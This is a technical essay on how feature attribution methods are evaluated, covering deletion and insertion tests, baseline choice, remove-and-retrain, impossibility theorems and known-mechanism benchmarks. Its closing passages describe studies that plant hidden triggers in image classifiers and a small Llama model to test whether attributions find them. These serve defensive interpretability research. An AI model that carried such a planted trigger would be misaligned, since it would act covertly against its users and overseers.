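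The proposition would hold if the test subtracted the noise. If the noise averaged zero, every order would tie, because the expected output would stay at 8. When the noise can raise the output, the reversal appears only if the test scores the size of the change instead of the output itself.

The broader claim still holds, because switching between two ordinary baselines can reverse the order. Suppose the dataset average is $(4, 0)$. Replacing $x_1$ with its average lowers the output by 1, and replacing $x_2$ lowers it by 3. The deletion score is then 4.5 with $x_2$ first and 5.5 with $x_1$ first, so the gradient ranking scores better. For any baseline $b$, the drop for feature $i$ equals its occlusion attribution, $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, so the analyst has the same freedom to choose the baseline in the test as in the attributions it is supposed to evaluate.

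### Rankings of methods on photographs

Picard and colleagues ran the tests on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images. Their 11 baselines included zeros, the average colour of the dataset, a random colour, two kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking varied widely between baselines, and Picard and colleagues warn that someone could pick a baseline to favour a particular method.

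The insertion rankings, based on 14,000 explanations, were much steadier. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by how far the network's internal representation of it was from that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of the baseline. Picard and colleagues argue that the highest insertion score goes to whichever method gets back to images resembling the training data in the fewest steps, and that this explains the steadier rankings.

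That explanation fits the measurements, but it doesn't show that the insertion rankings are wrong. A method could also come first with every baseline because it finds the most important pixels. The insertion rankings may be less consistent on other models. On a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, they varied somewhat across nine baselines, and the deletion rankings were as unreliable as before.

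Unfamiliar images also affect deletion tests. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random masking in its comparison and concluded that the output falls both because the image loses information and because isolated missing pixels make it unlike the training data. A steep early fall can be misleading for a related reason. In a test in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the output fell fastest at first for Integrated Gradients, then stopped falling. The review links this to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a network. The test filled in missing pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts, but this natural-looking replacement didn't prevent the problem.

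### A baseline made for the model

Picard and colleagues propose that a baseline should remove information and keep the images close to the training distribution. They measure how much information a baseline removes by how far the network's class scores fall. None of the existing baselines did both, and those that removed more information tended to produce images less like the training data. Most baselines also contained information of their own. The network often predicted a class with confidence when given images made only of a baseline.

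A generative model could fill the deleted region with realistic content, but this can put back the information that the test is meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the test deletes it, and the generative model fills the region with more snow. The classifier's output barely changes, so the correct attribution gets a poor score.

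To solve this, they construct a baseline image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that only the last layer's constant terms determine the class scores. To keep the image fairly natural, the optimiser fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and changes only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. In their measurements, this baseline gave a better trade-off between the two criteria than existing baselines.

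It is an improvement by those criteria, but that doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. An image that produces no activations as a whole may produce some when the test pastes pieces of it into a photograph. The constant terms of the last layer can also give some classes higher scores than others. Since the baseline differs for each network, a comparison between two networks also compares two perturbations. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image.

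### Retraining after the removal

Another remedy is to test a network that has been trained on altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) propose this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A better attribution method should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

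In a control experiment, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 4 informative features out of 16, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while the test was removing uninformative features, so the bad ranking looked good. With ROAR, accuracy didn't fall until the test had removed all the uninformative features, 75% of the total.

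On three collections of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies. ROAR has two limitations that affect how to interpret these results.

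First, ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. The earlier model $f = x_1$ ignores $x_2$. But if $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ in the data, the new model that ROAR trains after removing $x_1$ learns to use $x_2$ and loses no accuracy. The attributions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ therefore get the same score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is different and that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. But *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. That seems right, so ROAR suits explanations of the data better than explanations of one model.

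Changes to an attribution map can also improve its ROAR score without adding any information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed attribution maps without using the model or the data, and often improved their ROAR scores. They trace this to a bias in ROAR towards blurry masks. Blurriness may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. It doesn't explain why plain gradients did worse than random rankings, which are even more scattered. One possible reason is that the replaced pixels can trace an object's outline, which a retrained network can learn to recognise.

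Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduced a related benchmark, ROAD, partly to reduce this computation, but Song and colleagues found the same association with blurriness with ROAD too.

### Combining and averaging scores

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep the original model and change the score. They delete features twice, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. With the same baseline, the second run passes through the same images as insertion, in reverse. Their score, called Symmetric Relevance Gain, is the difference between the two:

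$$\operatorname{SRG} = \operatorname{Ins} - \operatorname{Del}.$$

Changes that affect both runs equally, such as a general fall in the output on strange images, should partly cancel. Blücher and colleagues report that the score ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of removing features.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines and found that the rankings still varied. They suggest that the earlier study included no baselines that remove a lot of information. If so, the two results are compatible, because 40 similar baselines can produce less disagreement than 10 varied ones.

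Subtraction can't remove the dependence in general, as the linear example shows. With two features, the combined score equals the drop in output from replacing the feature ranked first. If the replacement values are zeros, the score is 5 when $x_1$ is ranked first and 3 when $x_2$ is. If they are the dataset average, $(4, 0)$, the scores are 1 and 3, so the best order still reverses.

Another option is to average the scores over several baselines. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a black image, a uniform grey image and a blurred copy of the photograph. No single baseline then determines the result, but the analyst still has to choose the baselines and their weights, as with averaged attributions. In the linear example, averaging the deletion scores over zeros and $(4, 0)$ gives 3.5 for both orders. Giving slightly more weight to either baseline breaks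 the tie in favour of the order that scores better under that baseline. The paper also reports the results for each baseline separately, so readers can see whether the ranking of the methods changes.

### Training an attribution to pass the test

If a good attribution is one with a low deletion score and a high insertion score, it makes sense to optimise those scores directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this with Ra-NEM in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Schinagl and colleagues had already published a method that optimises the curves directly, though Møller, Ibragimov and Igel write that they know of no earlier one.

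Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce attributions for a fixed classifier. For each training image, it draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest attributions, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. The second network is trained to keep the classifier's probability for its original prediction high. Since $k$ varies, the network has to learn a full ranking rather than a single set of important pixels. Choosing the top $k$ has no useful derivative, so Møller and colleagues estimate one using random noise and a smooth approximation. After training, the network computes attributions for a new image in about 4 milliseconds.

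They scored nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by taking the insertion score, computed with blurring, and subtracting the deletion score, computed with zeros. NEMt in the table is an earlier method of the same type.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | Integrated Gradients, 0.456 |
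| VGG16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that it can fail because it predicts an attribution from what it learned in training, while most of the other methods query the classifier on the image being explained.

The test images were new, but the test used two of the three replacements from training. To check whether this mattered, Møller and colleagues trained versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with only one replacement each. The scores were 0.450 with blurring, 0.465 with noise and 0.464 with zeros, compared with 0.468 for all three. This is good evidence that Ra-NEM's advantage doesn't depend on training with the same replacements used in the test.

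They also conclude that the ranking of methods is stable across replacements, but their own figures give reason to doubt this. On ConvNeXt, RISE beat Integrated Gradients when both tests used the same replacement, whether noise, zeros or blurring. In the main comparison, which mixed zeros and blurring, Integrated Gradients scored 0.332 and RISE only 0.253. Unless some other setting also differed, changing how the replacements were paired reversed the ranking of the two methods.

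Møller and colleagues treat deletion and insertion as equivalent when the baseline is the same. This is true of their formula for deletion, which removes the least important features first and so runs insertion backward. It isn't true of the usual test. Consider the model

$$h(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \max(0.6\,x_1,\ x_2 x_3)$$

at $(1, 1, 1)$, with zeros as the baseline. The best order for insertion starts with $x_1$ and gives outputs of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The best order for deletion is $x_2, x_1, x_3$, which gives 0.6, 0 and 0. Starting with $x_1$ instead gives 1, 0 and 0. The two tests therefore prefer different rankings even though the model, the input and the baseline are the same.

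No ranking can be best for every value of $k$ here either, because the best single feature to keep is $x_1$ but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$. Assuming that the best set of $k$ features always contains the best smaller set rules out such cases, but Møller and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for many models.

Direct optimisation can also exploit weaknesses in the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network trained on individual pixels could learn to target artefacts that disturb a particular architecture. They therefore rank square regions of varying size during training and penalise isolated peaks in the attribution. These precautions are sensible, but they show that the researchers wouldn't accept every attribution with an excellent score. They describe deletion and insertion as proxies for explanation quality.

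Their method can also adjust itself to the image that the test will score. On one vision transformer, three such adjustments raised its insertion score minus its deletion score from 0.473 to 0.527. The best competitor, a perturbation method called TIS, scored 0.496. But TIS stayed ahead on two measures that the training didn't target. For example, dimming the parts of the image that the attribution map marked as less important made the classifier more confident for 45.6% of images with TIS and 42.3% with the adjusted method.

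A high score from a trained method shows that it is good at finding pixels that preserve or destroy the prediction under the chosen replacements. The effect of these pixels on the prediction is a real property of the classifier, and knowing it helps a developer who wants to find which parts of a blurred photograph would be enough to restore the prediction. But when the training objective and the test are the same, a high score is not independent evidence that the attribution is a good explanation. The same was true of the explanation that Yeh and colleagues optimised for infidelity.

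## What can be concluded from an attribution?

People read attributions to draw conclusions about a model, such as that raising a feature would raise the output, or that the model ignores the feature. They often treat one number as the answer to three different questions:

- **Sensitivity:** how would the output change if the feature changed slightly?
- **Contribution:** how much of the output does the feature account for, relative to a baseline?
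- **Use:** does the feature affect the output for any input at all?

The five models below have only one feature. At $x = 2$ they all give an output of 1, and the baseline is zero.

| Model | Effect of a small increase in $x$ | Contribution | Does the model use $x$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x - 1, 0)$ | Output rises | 1 | Yes |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | None | 1 | Yes |
| $\min(x, 3 - x)$ | Output falls | 1 | Yes |
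| $\max\big(1 - x, \min(x, 1)\big)$ | None | 0 | Yes |
| $1$ | None | 0 | No |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(2) - f(0)$, so Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion all give the contribution in the table. If the attribution is 1, increasing $x$ may raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. An attribution of 0 doesn't show that the model ignores $x$, since the fourth model's output drops to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$.

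Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that made the mistake of taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a test. A user knows what class of models $f$ belongs to and sees its attribution at $x$. She wants to tell apart two behaviours within a distance $\delta$ of $x_j$, such as an output that rises with feature $j$ and one that falls. Her rule $h$ turns the attribution into a probability of answering "falling". Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ contain the models with the specified rising behaviour and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those with the falling behaviour. For every rule,

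$$\inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big] + \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)) \le 1.$$

The first term is the user's lowest chance of being right across all rising models, and the second is the same for falling models. Tossing a coin gives $0.5 + 0.5$, and always answering "rising" gives $1 + 0$. In this sense, the user can't do better than random guessing.

The theorem has four conditions:

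- The attribution method is complete relative to the average output over a baseline distribution, which is usually a single input for Integrated Gradients and the training data for SHAP.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- Some of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of $x_j$. One sufficiently different training example is enough.
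- The model class is rich enough to combine either behaviour near $x$ with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't.

Interventional SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but don't prove one.

The proof uses models that depend on feature $j$ alone, so that $f(x) = f_j(x_j)$. Linearity and completeness then give

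$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline distribution. The behaviour near $x$ fixes the first term. But the average also includes values far from $x_j$, and we can bend the function there without changing it near $x$. Raising it far away lowers the attribution, and lowering it raises the attribution, so any local behaviour can go with any attribution. We can therefore build a rising model and a falling model with the same $\phi$. The rule answers "falling" with the same probability $h(\phi)$ for both, so it is right with probability $1 - h(\phi)$ for one and $h(\phi)$ for the other, which add up to 1.

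The first and third models in the table are such a pair. They also have the same outputs at $x$ and at the baseline, so knowing those outputs wouldn't help the user.

The theorem shows that an attribution can't guarantee the inference unless the user knows more about the model. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is right half the time on the models people train. A rule that worked for 99% of trained networks would still fail this standard if a single pair of models in the class shared an attribution. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that attributions "often fail" to test properties of a model, but the theorem doesn't establish how often.

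The result is still stronger in one respect than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues. That theorem guarantees that an explanation fails on some neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood may extend far from $x$. Here the failure is in the immediate surroundings of $x$, where people usually want to apply the explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues derive the same limit for two practical tasks, recourse and detecting spurious features. In recourse, the user wants to know whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output on average. When checking for a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, the user wants to know whether the output responds to the feature at all.

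One published result covers models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of $X^n$ over the baseline distribution is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, take $x^2 - x$ and a baseline that is equally likely to be $-0.8$ or $0.8$. The slope at 1 is $+1$, but the attribution is $0 - 0.64 = -0.64$. The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the published statement omits this assumption. Without it, the two signs can agree for almost all of the models.

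### Does the gradient avoid the problem?

The gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, a task on which complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. However, how small the change must be depends on the model. If we fix the size first and allow any piecewise linear model, the output can be flat at $x$ and rise steeply a little further away, and the gradient at $x$ won't show the rise.

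Günther and colleagues reach a similar limit by a different argument. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the prediction. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity). The gradient is not informative in this sense if all we know about the model is that it is differentiable and its outputs are bounded. For instance, $x + 0.001 \sin(5000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between $-4$ and 6. SHAP isn't informative about decision trees in general either.

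Both explanations become informative under stronger assumptions, which are small slopes and curvature for the gradient and shallow trees for SHAP. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a region around $x$. Günther and colleagues say that without such additions, these explanations provide no tangible information about complex models. That seems too strong for someone who only wants the slope at $x$, which the gradient gives exactly, but it is a fair warning to anyone who uses that slope to predict the output elsewhere.

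### What happens on trained networks

Training produces only some of the functions that a network could represent, so the theorems leave open whether attributions work in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attribution predicted which direction raised the output, and whether its size identified the features that changed the output most.

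SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of each feature's minimum value generally did better than a baseline of zeros, but both were often near chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses Gaussian noise did much better on some tabular tasks, but all the methods were near chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simpler, which would make a slope at $x$ a better guide to nearby inputs. They report similar results when the range of variation was as small as 1% or as large as 50%.

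These experiments are good evidence against reading the direction of a local effect from a SHAP value. Both tasks concern changes around $x$, which suits local methods, so they don't test whether SHAP measures contributions correctly. The image results may also be weak evidence about larger regions, since each feature was a single pixel.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs needed for that task. To learn whether another \$10,000 of income would get an applicant approved, a lender needs to run the model only once, with the higher income.

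Searching over many possible changes takes more computation. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, each of which can change by up to 5%, and the output can change by no more than the largest change to any pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing about 20,000 random inputs would detect a 1% effect on the output with over 90% probability and produce no false positives.

The formula actually requires about 22,000 inputs, and it assumes that the effect isn't concentrated at the edge of the region. If the output changes only when all ten pixels are near their maximum, random sampling needs about 22 million inputs. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per pixel has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ inputs, and one of them is certain to be close enough to reveal the effect.

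Each additional pixel triples the size of the grid, so this approach is impractical for large groups of features. The guarantee also requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, which developers of large networks may not know. Direct querying is therefore most useful when the question involves a few specified changes, as it often does for applicants and auditors.

### One number per feature cannot describe interactions

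Even for questions about contribution, a list of attributions leaves something out. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the drop in output when all the features in $S$ become zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S = 0}) \qquad \text{whenever } |S| = n.$$

Occlusion with zeros satisfies sensitivity-$n$ for $n = 1$ by construction. When $n$ is the total number of features, sensitivity-$n$ is the same as completeness with a zero baseline.

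Ancona and colleagues state that the five methods they study (gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and occlusion) satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. For example, in the redundant model $g = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, both attributions must be 0 for $n = 1$, as in occlusion, but they must add up to 1 for $n = 2$. With ten features, sums of the ten attributions would have to match the drops in output for 1,023 sets of features.

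Some nonlinear models have no interactions, meaning no two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The proof wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model has such a pair. The running example, $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$, is nonlinear but has none. At $(2, 1)$, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give $(1, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts the drop for every set. Gradient times input fails even for $n = 1$ because $x_1$ has saturated. Curvature alone therefore makes only some methods fail, but any method that gives one number per feature can fail when features interact.

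Ancona and colleagues also measured how much this matters. They removed random sets of features from about a thousand inputs per dataset and correlated the summed attributions with the drops in output. Occlusion did best for small sets, but its correlation fell as the sets grew, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better for larger sets. For a shallow network that classified movie reviews, all the methods had almost perfect correlations at nearly every size, which suggests that each word's contribution depended little on the other words. Developers can run this test on their own models to estimate how much a list of attributions omits.

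### Conclusions about the world

A feature can affect a model's output without being related to what the model predicts. Suppose a disease and age both raise blood pressure, but the disease is equally common at every age. A sensible model for the disease subtracts the pressure expected at a patient's age from her measured pressure. If her reading is 150 and the expected value is 140, the model's output is 10. Compared with an average patient, for whom both values are 130, her reading contributes $+20$ and her age contributes $-10$.

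Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call a feature like age a suppressor variable. Age carries no information about the disease, but the model needs it to remove irrelevant variation from the blood pressure reading. They report that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give non-zero attributions to such variables. A doctor who sees a large attribution for age might wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor, or reject a good model for relying on something irrelevant.

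Whether this model "uses" age depends on the comparison. The output changes if a clerk enters the wrong age, but not if the patient grows older and her blood pressure rises by the expected amount. Haufe and colleagues argue that a high attribution for a protected attribute, such as race or gender, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses it to make predictions. That is reasonable if "use" means that the output varies with the attribute across the population. But an auditor may want to know whether two people with otherwise identical records get different scores, and in this model they do.

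Many researchers treat explanations of a model as findings about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% did this. In simulations, SHAP and LIME often gave the wrong sign for a feature's effect on the outcome, even when the true relationship was linear, the features were independent and the model was accurate.

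Much of the problem with SHAP is that, for a linear model, it multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's distance from its average. A feature that raises the outcome therefore gets a negative attribution for anyone who is below average on it. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing the attribution by that distance, which recovers the weight in a linear model, and averaging explanations over several accurate models. They found that both steps help but don't remove the errors.

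When features are correlated, the ranking depends on which accurate model the researcher trains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the feature SHAP ranked highest was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. It argues that no ranking from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. The paper presents this as a limit on relying on one model, and accepts that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly.

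### The uses that remain

The theorems rule out certain guarantees, but an attribution can still be useful without them if someone checks what it suggests. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses about the data, which researchers then test by other means. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* uses SHAP in this exploratory way. The researchers compare two networks trained on people's choices between gambles, compute how much each feature of a gamble contributes to the difference between the networks' predictions, and look for patterns in those values.

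Some of the clearest successes of attribution have come from debugging. Attributions helped developers notice that the molecule network couldn't distinguish certain atoms and that the newsgroup classifier relied on email headers. Haufe and colleagues, despite their criticism, cite a case where attributions helped researchers discover that a watermark was confounding an image classifier. In each case the developers could confirm the fault from the architecture, the data or further tests, so the conclusion didn't rest on the attribution alone.

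Successful cases don't show how often attributions would miss a fault. Measuring that requires planting faults in advance. Casper and colleagues (2023) did this by training image classifiers to respond to a hidden trigger, then measuring how closely the maps from 16 attribution methods matched the trigger's location. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map. The measure is harsh, since a map that highlights part of a trigger and some of the background could score poorly and still alert a developer. However, highlighting a single correct pixel and nothing else would have been enough to beat the blank map.

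Ziegler and colleagues (2022) put attributions to a more demanding use, showing people which words most influenced a text classifier to help them edit passages until the classifier made a mistake. This helped people find new failures, but it took a lot of effort, and they searched only for small variations on existing passages. Attributions suit this task because people can check each edit by running the classifier on the edited passage, so a misleading attribution wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion about the model.

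## What could justify one perturbation over another?

In classical sensitivity analysis, an input's range represents uncertainty about its value, so analysts can check the range against evidence. An attribution for a single prediction needs some other basis for its perturbation. Researchers have looked for one in axioms, in models so simple that the right explanation seems obvious, and in the purpose of the explanation. If none of these determines the choice, the analyst can still report which perturbation they used.

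### Axioms

Completeness can hold for any baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer one, and adding other standard axioms doesn't help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* studies methods that are complete for a given baseline, are linear in the model, and give zero to any feature the model ignores. If a model depends on only one feature, these axioms assign that feature the whole change in output from the baseline. The running example, $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$, is the sum of two such models, so at $(2, 1)$ every method that satisfies the axioms with a baseline $b$ must give

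$$\big(1 - \min(b_1, 1),\ 0.5\,(1 - b_2)\big).$$

For this model, the axioms determine the attribution once the analyst has chosen $b$, but they don't restrict the choice of $b$. They therefore allow both zeros and the dataset averages, which give the two conflicting attributions from earlier.

The analyst can't avoid choosing a baseline by requiring the attributions to add up to $f(x)$ itself. Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of 5. It ignores all the features, so every attribution must be zero, but the attributions must also add up to 5.

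The paper finds a similar contradiction with a local version of the zero rule, which gives a feature zero wherever small changes to it have no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes of at least 30 and 0 for lower ones. For an applicant with an income of 60, small changes make no difference, so the local rule gives income an attribution of zero. But if the baseline income is 10, completeness requires an attribution of 1. An analyst therefore has to choose between completeness and the local rule.

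The paper concludes that the usual axioms are too restrictive and proposes keeping only linearity. It adds a continuity condition, under which attributions converge whenever a sequence of models converges uniformly. Every method that meets both conditions has the form

$$\phi_j = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

where the measure $\mu_{j,x}$ assigns positive or negative weights to inputs. For occlusion, the weight is $+1$ at $x$ and $-1$ at the input with feature $j$ replaced. Explaining a prediction then amounts to choosing these measures, which act as perturbation distributions with signed weights.

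The paper starts with models that output 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside it. The analyst decides how to explain a box, and the explanation of any continuous model follows by approximating the model with a sum of boxes. With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice is to attribute to each feature the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly. But if the model is $f = x_1$, this choice gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0.5, although the output doesn't depend on $x_2$. A different way of explaining boxes would avoid this, so the framework simplifies the choice but still leaves it to the analyst.

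The continuity condition also excludes some common methods. For example, the function $0.001 \sin\big(5000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$ is always within 0.001 of zero, but at $(1, 1)$ Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives it attributions of $(5, -5)$, as does the plain gradient. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies the condition because it is a weighted sum of finitely many outputs.

The paper also tries to select measures by optimising a score. For linear models with known weights, it maximises recall, the share of important features whose attributions exceed a threshold. Giving every feature the same large attribution would achieve perfect recall, so the paper also analyses precision. The best measures generally depend on the model's weights. The paper acknowledges that optimising a score in this way requires a correct answer to compare the attributions with.

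### Recovering a simple model

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proposes a test that seems to have a correct answer. If the model is already as simple as the surrogate, the explanation should be the model itself. A method passes this model-recovery test if at least one noise distribution of the type it uses makes the surrogate equal to the model. Han and colleagues call the test a sanity check.

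It leads them to different recommendations for different kinds of input:

- For continuous features, they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which add noise and recover a linear model's weights. They also accept versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that leave out the multiplication by the input.
- For features that are only ever on or off, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, because continuous noise would create invalid inputs.
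- For features with several discrete values, they find no suitable method among the eight they study, and suggest designing one.

One objection to on/off perturbations of continuous features is that they sample too few values. Suppose a model outputs $\sin(\pi x)$, the input is $x = 1$, and turning the feature off sets $x$ to 0. The output is 0 in both cases, so a surrogate that always outputs 0 fits both points perfectly but misses the curve between them.

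To test the principle, they explained 100 predictions from a linear regression model of life expectancy. As the algebra predicts, the gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, while the other five methods returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. Logistic regression on home-equity loans gave similar results, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software works as expected.

Model recovery doesn't determine the width of the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad recovers a linear model exactly with any amount of noise, because the model's gradient is the same everywhere. For a nonlinear model such as the running example, SmoothGrad's attribution still depends on the width. Han and colleagues accept that the analyst must find the neighbourhood "most suitable in the given context".

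The test also assumes that a linear model's weights are its correct explanation. This is right for someone who wants to know how the output responds to changes. The investor in the earlier example wanted to know where her capital came from. For her, the correct explanation is each weight multiplied by the amount invested, which is what the methods that fail the test give.

### Models with known mechanisms

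Another approach is to build models whose workings are known and check attributions against them. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide a collection of such models in *XAI-Units* and compare them to unit tests in software. Each model isolates a single behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another or a logical "or". They also train ordinary networks on the same tasks.

Knowing how a model works doesn't by itself give a correct attribution. Lee and colleagues derived most of their reference attributions by setting features to a baseline, usually zero, so these "correct" answers already depend on a choice of perturbation. Their simplest model was a weighted sum, on which gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both had zero error. Both methods fail the model-recovery test on the same kind of model. For $x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(5, 1)$, model recovery requires $(1, 3)$ and a zero-baseline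 reference requires $(5, 3)$. The two tests therefore rank different features first, even though everyone understands the model.

Some of the tests avoid this problem, so developers can use them to find faults without first agreeing on a baseline. In one classifier, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. Their attributions should be zero whatever replacement value is used. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the Captum library, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced it to zero.

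The benchmark can also separate disagreements about perturbations from errors in computation. On the models with cancelling features, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470, compared with 0.055 for a method that samples random orders of the features. Both estimate Shapley values, so if they used the same baseline, the gap comes from estimation error.

Results on the hand-built models carried over only partly to trained networks:

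| Task and method | Error on hand-built network | Error on trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling features, Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Cancelling features, Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Logical "or", gradient times input | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Logical "or", Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.034 |

Shapley sampling was clearly better than Integrated Gradients on the cancelling features in the hand-built network, but the two methods were about equal in the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-built network pushes gradients to zero, while training may spread the same behaviour over many units. On the "or" task, the two networks gave almost the same outputs on the test inputs, but the error of gradient times input differed between them by a factor of about 50. The data contain only true and false values, so they don't determine a network's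 slope between those values.

The language-model test shows a larger drop. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. In the version trained to respond most reliably, removing one token at a time scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley sampling 0.669 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. In the other version, which kept more of its ordinary abilities, the scores were 0.078, 0.057 and $-0.006$. The methods ranked in the same order, but even the best one placed little attribution on the trigger. Removing one token at a time also suits a model that responds to a single word. If a prompt contained the trigger twice, removing either copy might change nothing.

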